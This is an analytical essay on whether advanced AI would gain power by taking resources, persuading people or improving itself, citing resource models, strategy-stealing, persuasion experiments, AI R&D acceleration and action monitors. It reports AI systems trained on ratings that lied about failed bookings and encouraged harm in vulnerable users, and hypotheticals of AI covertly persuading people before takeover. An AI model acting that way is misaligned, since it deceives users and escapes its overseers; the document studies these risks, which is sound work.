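The agent is indifferent to a region if *U*<sub>*i*</sub> is the same whatever state the region is in. A "cheap lunch" is a plan in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra, such as building solar panels that generate more energy than it took to build them.

Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region *i*, and let *u*\* be what it can get from them with the resources from a cheap lunch there. Let Δ*u*<sub>*i*</sub> be the largest difference that the state of region *i* could make to the agent's utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from region *i* if

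*u*\* > *u* + Δ*u*<sub>*i*</sub>

For an agent that is indifferent to the region, Δ*u*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0, so it takes the resources if they are any use to it elsewhere. An agent that cares a little about the region will still take them if they are useful enough.

Their "Bit Universe" illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into a disordered X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

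Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010 and want it to stay that way, and the only other region reads 0000. The agent could leave the people's region alone, burn two bits in the other region and flip the remaining two to 1, for a utility of 2. If it is indifferent to the people's region, it does better by burning all four bits there to flip all four bits in the other region, for a utility of 4. The people's region then reads XXXX. If instead each 1 in their region is worth 1.5 to the agent and each 1 elsewhere is worth 1, it burns bits in the other region to turn theirs into 1111, which isn't what they wanted either.

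#### What the model says about trade and resistance

The people's wish for 1010 doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent would gain nothing by getting them to like XXXX, because they can't stop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat other agents as part of a region and assume the agent can predict the effects of its actions there. Regions affect each other only through the agent's own resources, so people in one region can't send help to another or retaliate there. The model can therefore show what an agent would do with others' resources if taking them were worthwhile, but not that taking them would be worthwhile in a world where people fight back.

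The model does let an agent get resources from a region by trading, but the agent trades only as long as trade gets it more than taking would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to answer Waser and Hall, who had expected intelligent machines to behave ethically because cooperation and trade are so useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the same condition is reason to expect cooperation from a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also argue that an AI wouldn't leave people alone just because space contains so many resources, since it could use the Earth's as well. The Earth is rich in energy, with each square metre of land receiving about 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day.

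Preference influence fits into this comparison the same way trade does. Suppose people hold resources worth 100 to an agent. The agent could spend resources worth 10 to win them over, after which they would put 80 to work for its goal, for a net gain of 70. Or it could take all 100 and lose 60 in the fight, for a net gain of 40. Winning them over is better unless the agent becomes capable enough to take everything while losing less than 30.

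How capable an agent has to be to reach this point depends on how much it still needs people to do. A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* asked what an extremely persuasive AI would do with its power if it couldn't run civilization without humans. Another replied that it would convince everyone that people had solved the alignment problem, speed up the deployment of robots that could run civilization, and then take over. An agent might thus use influence to make itself independent of people, though the AI in this example changes people's beliefs rather than their preferences.

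Self-improvement also becomes less urgent for an agent without opponents. Bostrom describes a threshold of capability above which a patient, well-coordinated agent that faced no opposition and took care to avoid disasters could eventually colonize much of the accessible universe. He thinks this threshold is quite low, and that humanity may already be above it. An agent above it would still improve itself, but it could take its time developing any skill it lacked, so starting out smarter would make little difference to where it ended up.

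None of this applies if several agents have similar power and must take each other into account. It also doesn't apply to an agent whose final goal concerns what people want. An AI that wanted people to love stripes, rather than just wanting stripes, would care about their preferences however powerful it became.

### Strategies that others can copy

In a world of many agents, how an agent does relative to the others is often what matters. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines that an AI with goals unlike ours controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that humans should then end up with 99% of the universe. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI at gaining influence, by symmetry each group should get as much as the AI does.

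This works only if the groups can do whatever the AI can. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size could use a similar one to gain about as much "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

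Christiano thinks the assumption works best for gathering resources. If an AI finds a clever way to make money, an AI that serves humans can make money for them in the same way. The same could apply to much self-improvement. If the AI with 1% doubles its efficiency and everybody else copies it, everyone has more, but the AI's share is still 1%. Christiano also believes that our actions hardly affect how much there is to share in the very long run, which depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Colonizing space a few decades sooner would add little, because astronomical events take many millions of years. For an agent that cares mainly about the distant future, an improvement that everyone copies is therefore worth much less than one that gives its own preferences more weight.

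Changing human values might be a strategy that others can't copy. Christiano imagines a case in which it is easier to get people to accept a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to get them to pursue something subtler. People who hold the simple ideology can then spread it by persuasion, while those with other values have no equally effective message. In the Moran process, the people with other values would have a *w* below 1.

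Such an asymmetry helps an AI only if its values, or others that serve them, happen to be easy to spread. A love of paperclips isn't obviously easy to spread, but an AI that wants to make paperclips could instead promote a simpler preference that helps it do so, such as a wish to let machines run their own affairs.

Christiano describes a second way persuasion could undermine human influence. Suppose a capable AI does whatever a person called Paul wants. Someone who changed what Paul wants would also gain the help of his AI. The more capable the AI became, the more others would gain by changing Paul's preferences, so one agent's self-improvement can make influence more attractive to the rest. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only in carefully controlled settings, but Christiano thinks people may be unwilling to do this and might find it harder to avoid each other than to avoid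 physical dangers.

Christiano accepts that each generation's values give way to the next's, and he welcomes some changes in values that come from argument and reflection. But if a computer searched through possible arguments until it found one that could convince someone to maximize the universe's complexity, he wouldn't conclude that the person's new goal was probably fine.

Self-improvement may also be a strategy that others can't copy. Christiano considers this the most important way the assumption that strategies can be copied could fail. Suppose people can build very capable AI but can't give it their own goals, and every capable AI turns out to want paperclips. Then building AI is a useful strategy only for someone who also wants paperclips. If, as Salib expects, an AI can't align its successor, it would have the same problem as the humans. Self-improvement would then give more influence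 to whichever goals capable systems tend to end up with, and the AI that started the process might not share those goals.

An agent can also gain a larger share of influence without using either route. If an AI devotes all its resources to the distant future and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the AI ended up with about 10% of the influence. He expects this advantage to be limited, partly because a majority could tax savers.

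Wei Dai, who helped Christiano identify several of these problems, doubts that strategy-stealing should be the default assumption. People make mistakes about what serves their long-term goals, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than a rival that exploits them. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that people could ask their AI systems to gather flexible influence without working out the strategy themselves. But he also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because doing so seemed wise at the time.

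Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough that we can mostly act as if it were. A majority can also stop the minority instead of copying it. That makes open persuasion risky for an agent with 1% of the world, and gives it reason to look for influence that the other 99% don't notice or don't mind.

### Power that comes from other people

Bostrom's case for self-improvement assumes that greater intelligence brings greater power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that our ancestors' brains grew far more before modern humans appeared than afterwards, without any such gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a man is to a mouse. A member of the reading group replied that both kinds of machine could exist, and that we should still worry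 about the second kind.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a reason why a more intelligent agent might not be more powerful. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced much of what Bob enjoys, but it was mostly the intelligence of other people, who shared and saved up their discoveries. Bob also benefits from banks, instant messages and other ways of coordinating with strangers.

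If this is right, an AI twice as clever as any human would earn a larger share of the technology everyone uses, rather than get technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on the staff. So an AI somewhat cleverer than a person would normally do better to sell its work and buy what it needs than to accumulate private inventions.

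Grace allows for exceptions, such as fields where achievement depends on the few best people. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, the first AI to solve one surpasses all of humanity at that task, though it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. Bostrom's argument is much stronger if improving AI resembles this than if it resembles the Manhattan Project. An AI could also become something like a society by running many copies of itself. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating, which would give such a society a good start.

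Her objection suggests that a single AI that is only moderately superhuman would do better to win people's help than to improve itself alone. The AI could often get that help by paying for it, as Bob does, as long as people let it trade.

But Grace doubts that AI systems will usually receive wages, because they don't need them as motivation and their owners can keep the money. She also notes that a person's power depends on being a citizen, having a job and being listened to, and people may choose not to grant these things to AI. An AI might still gain a little influence by slipping its own message into the advertisements it writes for a client. To gain the right to own property, it would probably have to make people want to give it that right, and until then it would have no money of its own to pay them.

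## What current AI systems show about each route

An AI that wants people to grant it rights must be able to change their minds, and one that wants to build a better successor must be able to do AI research. Researchers have begun to measure both abilities in real systems, but separately and mostly by telling the systems what to do. We therefore know much more about what AI systems can do than about what they would choose to do.

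### Persuading people by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that compared leading language models with human persuaders. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

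The human persuaders included random members of the public and the top tenth or so of 1,154 people who competed in a persuasion tournament. They also included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group shifted people's agreement compared with the control group and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

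| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

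The debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them, reading its instructions, and looking up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

The debaters couldn't copy the AI's speed. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

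In the experiments, the AI matched but did not beat the best debaters when it wrote at human speed, but an AI need not write that slowly. This suggests that one LessWrong commenter was only partly right to expect superhuman persuasion to come late because evolution has made humans so good at it. Rivals with their own AI could presumably write faster too, so they may be able to copy this advantage.

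### Opinions, donations and lasting preferences

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour. The persuaders were an AI and 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, an increase about 3.2 times as large.

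These results don't show that the AI changed what people ultimately want. Agreement with a policy, like the voter's preference for a party, can depend on beliefs. The researchers told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, and its success rose with the number of claims it made, so it probably worked largely by changing beliefs. The donors may have already wanted to help children and learned that a small gift achieves more than they had thought. To find out whether anyone's final preferences had changed, the researchers would have had to correct every false claim and ask again.

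The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave new ratings, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time. Earlier follow-ups of conversations with AI had stopped at one or two months.

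If the effect faded steadily, its drop from 12.9 to 1.9 in ten months means it lost about 17% of what remained each month. The resource model's example of fading support assumed a monthly loss of 10%. At 17%, the small agent's support would be worth as much as an efficiency *e* of about 3.4 over ten months and 1.6 over fifty, instead of 4.2 and 2. This is only an illustration, because an opinion about policy is not a resource, and most of the fading may have happened in the first few weeks.

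An AI could renew its influence by talking to people again, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake. People may be harder to persuade when the decision matters more to them or when a friend argues the other side.

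### Manipulation learned from users' ratings

The AI systems in those experiments tried to persuade people because researchers told them to. A system can also learn to influence people without any such instruction. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get good ratings from users. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to more users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

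They tried this in four settings:

- **Booking.** The model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users rated it badly when it admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.
- **Therapy.** Users described a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
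- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree with whatever users believed, however extreme.

The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every case, but within a few rounds it began manipulating people in harmful ways, which it had an incentive to do. Another system with the same incentive might not.

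The model also learned whom to manipulate. In a version of the therapy setting, only some users were vulnerable, and their backgrounds included hints of this, such as being gullible or relying too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the rest sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations might easily miss the harmful ones.

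Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the model being trained sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

Little of this clearly influenced preferences. The booking model gave people false beliefs, and the therapy model approved of desires users already had. The advice setting comes closest, because undecided users became much more likely to go ahead. But the model achieved this partly by hiding the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues had also arranged for users who went ahead to have a good experience, which they admit is unrealistic. The users were simulated, and the model is now old. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted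 manipulation, but not how often it does so in the systems people use today.

### How much AI research AI does

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such scores may not reflect how much of the work AI does in practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concludes that evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has begun to publish some of this evidence.

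Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. The company rated its work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic calls AI "leading" the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

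Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such ratings and that it is risky to have AI judge work that AI produced.

The share of the work that AI does also doesn't measure how much faster a project goes. Suppose a project consists of 100 days of tasks that people must do one after another. If AI took over 26 days' worth and finished them instantly, the project would take 74 days and go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also helped people do another 64 days' worth in half the time, the project would take 42 days and go about 2.4 times as fast. In this example, much of the gain comes from work that AI only helps with, which the 26% figure leaves out.

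### How much faster the research goes

Researchers spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main estimate, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the figure was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

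METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old one without AI. METR also notes that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

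Anthropic had given lower estimates shortly before. Its technical document for the Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the document for another model, Opus 5.5, had estimated at least 1.5 times. thezvi also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell how much. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

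Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. The index figure is probably the most reliable, since it comes from test scores, while the estimate of how much of the change AI caused rests on METR's judgement.

The most dramatic figure, which deserves the least weight, comes from informal polls. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report,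 METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey on similar grounds, including its sample size and the framing of its questions.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without starting a process that keeps speeding up by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that would continue even if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the computing power for training, stopped growing. Anthropic's progress has sped up while such inputs were still growing, so METR's doubling doesn't show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

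In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The first factor compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power to train an equally capable model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so this factor is about 1. They estimate the last factor at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score. At that value, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

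With these numbers, progress accelerates only if the middle factor is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. This is because once algorithms are twice as efficient, it takes about twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same rate. If the 4.5 points gained from that doubling make AI useful enough to double research effort, progress continues at the same pace. It accelerates if they more than double research effort, and slows down if they raise it by less.

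To estimate the real gain, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. They assumed the gain was about zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and models had improved by 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5 times. They think even 9% is probably too high, because the staff very likely overestimated the gain and people's work is only part of research effort. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration was not under way, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

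The polls METR collected show how fragile this conclusion is. The 12-fold gain was about twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Claude Mythos 5. If both reports were accurate and measured research effort, the loop would now sustain itself as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. METR puts little trust in such reports, so neither assumption about them is likely to hold. But an average since early 2025 could hide a recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

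They also describe how a loop could start and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process to zero, the other would still use 50 units, so efficiency can at most double. Research might also run short of data, computing power for experiments or human judgement. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

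Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think gains are more likely at first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. An agent whose final goal depended on other skills might then benefit fairly little.

### Who decides to take each route

When Claude works on its successor, Anthropic's staff decide what to build and give Claude tasks. METR heard that AI advances this research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions. Self-improvement in this sense is already common, but it serves the developer's goals. We can't tell from the figures whether Claude would want a successor or what it would want that successor to care about.

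The figures therefore don't test Salib's prediction that AI systems would hold back from improving themselves, though they show that systems will do a lot of this work when people ask, as his critics expected. A system that wanted to hold back would have to refuse or sabotage the work while people and other programs were watching. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and a monitor checked each action before it took effect. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Agents can set off a monitor by mistake, so we can't tell from this number how many agents were pursuing goals of their own.

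Researchers also directed the persuasion experiments by choosing the policy or the charity, so the AI had nothing of its own to gain from people's agreement. The model that Williams and colleagues trained differs because nobody told it to manipulate anyone. But it may have manipulated people only because training rewarded it for doing so, and it had no way to improve itself instead.

### Why the numbers don't share a scale

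An AI raising three times as much as a canvasser and an AI making research go twice as fast are not directly comparable results, and neither measures how much an agent gains towards a goal. The fundraising figure compares an AI with a person in a ten-minute conversation, while the research figure compares a company using AI with the same company a year or two earlier.

To use these numbers in the resource model, we would have to convert them into changes in *L*, the share of others' resources that serves the agent's goal, and *e*, the agent's efficiency. A 13-point rise in agreement doesn't raise *L* by 0.13, because people can agree with something and do nothing about it. A gift of 21.3 pence out of £1 also doesn't mean that an AI could get 21% of what people own, because for someone with £1,000 in savings, 21.3 pence is about 0.02%.

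Doubling the pace of progress means that a year brings the improvement that used to take two, which also isn't the same as doubling *e*. How much this helps depends on the goal. The extra year of improvement might help an agent that writes software a lot but do almost nothing for one that needs people to give it land. Anthropic's progress also takes large data centres and many researchers, far more than the few minutes of computing needed for a conversation. But its results may last longer, because a better algorithm keeps working and an opinion may fade within months.

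### What a direct test would need

None of these studies let a system choose between the two routes. A test could use the chess robot's choice between a better algorithm, which would win 130 games in a full month, and a friendlier owner, which would result in 90 expected wins. If the initial chance that the owner leaves the robot on is *p*, the better algorithm results in 130*p* expected wins, so the two routes are equal when *p* is about 69%.

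An agent that chooses the best means to its goal should therefore influence the owner when *p* is well below 69% and upgrade itself when *p* is well above. An agent that has only learned a habit of persuading people, or of improving code, would do the same thing at 50% and at 95%. Varying *p* could distinguish these two kinds of agent, which observing a single choice can't do.

The experimenters would also have to make both routes take the same time and effort, and the agent should be able to carry out either one when it is the only option. The agent should know what each route is worth, and nobody should hint at which one they prefer. This is difficult with language models, because safety training teaches them to avoid manipulating people, while they will usually improve code if someone asks. One solution would be to describe both options neutrally in one version and call the influence option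 manipulation in another. If the agent's choice changed, it would depend on the description as well as the number of wins.

They would also have to make sure that the agent was changing the owner's preferences rather than his beliefs or incentives. With a simulated owner, they could record separately how much he likes chess and what he thinks the electricity costs, and see which the agent changed. With a human owner, they would have to correct any false claims and stop any payments before asking what he wanted. The upgrade should leave the agent's goal unchanged. A second version of the experiment could add a known risk of changing it, to see whether the agent holds back as Salib predicts.

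Finally, the experimenters could guarantee that the owner would leave the robot on, much as Ward and colleagues tested intentions by making an outcome happen anyway. An agent that wanted his support only to win at chess should then install the algorithm instead of trying to influence him. Repeating the test with final goals other than winning at chess would show whether agents still switch for the same reason.
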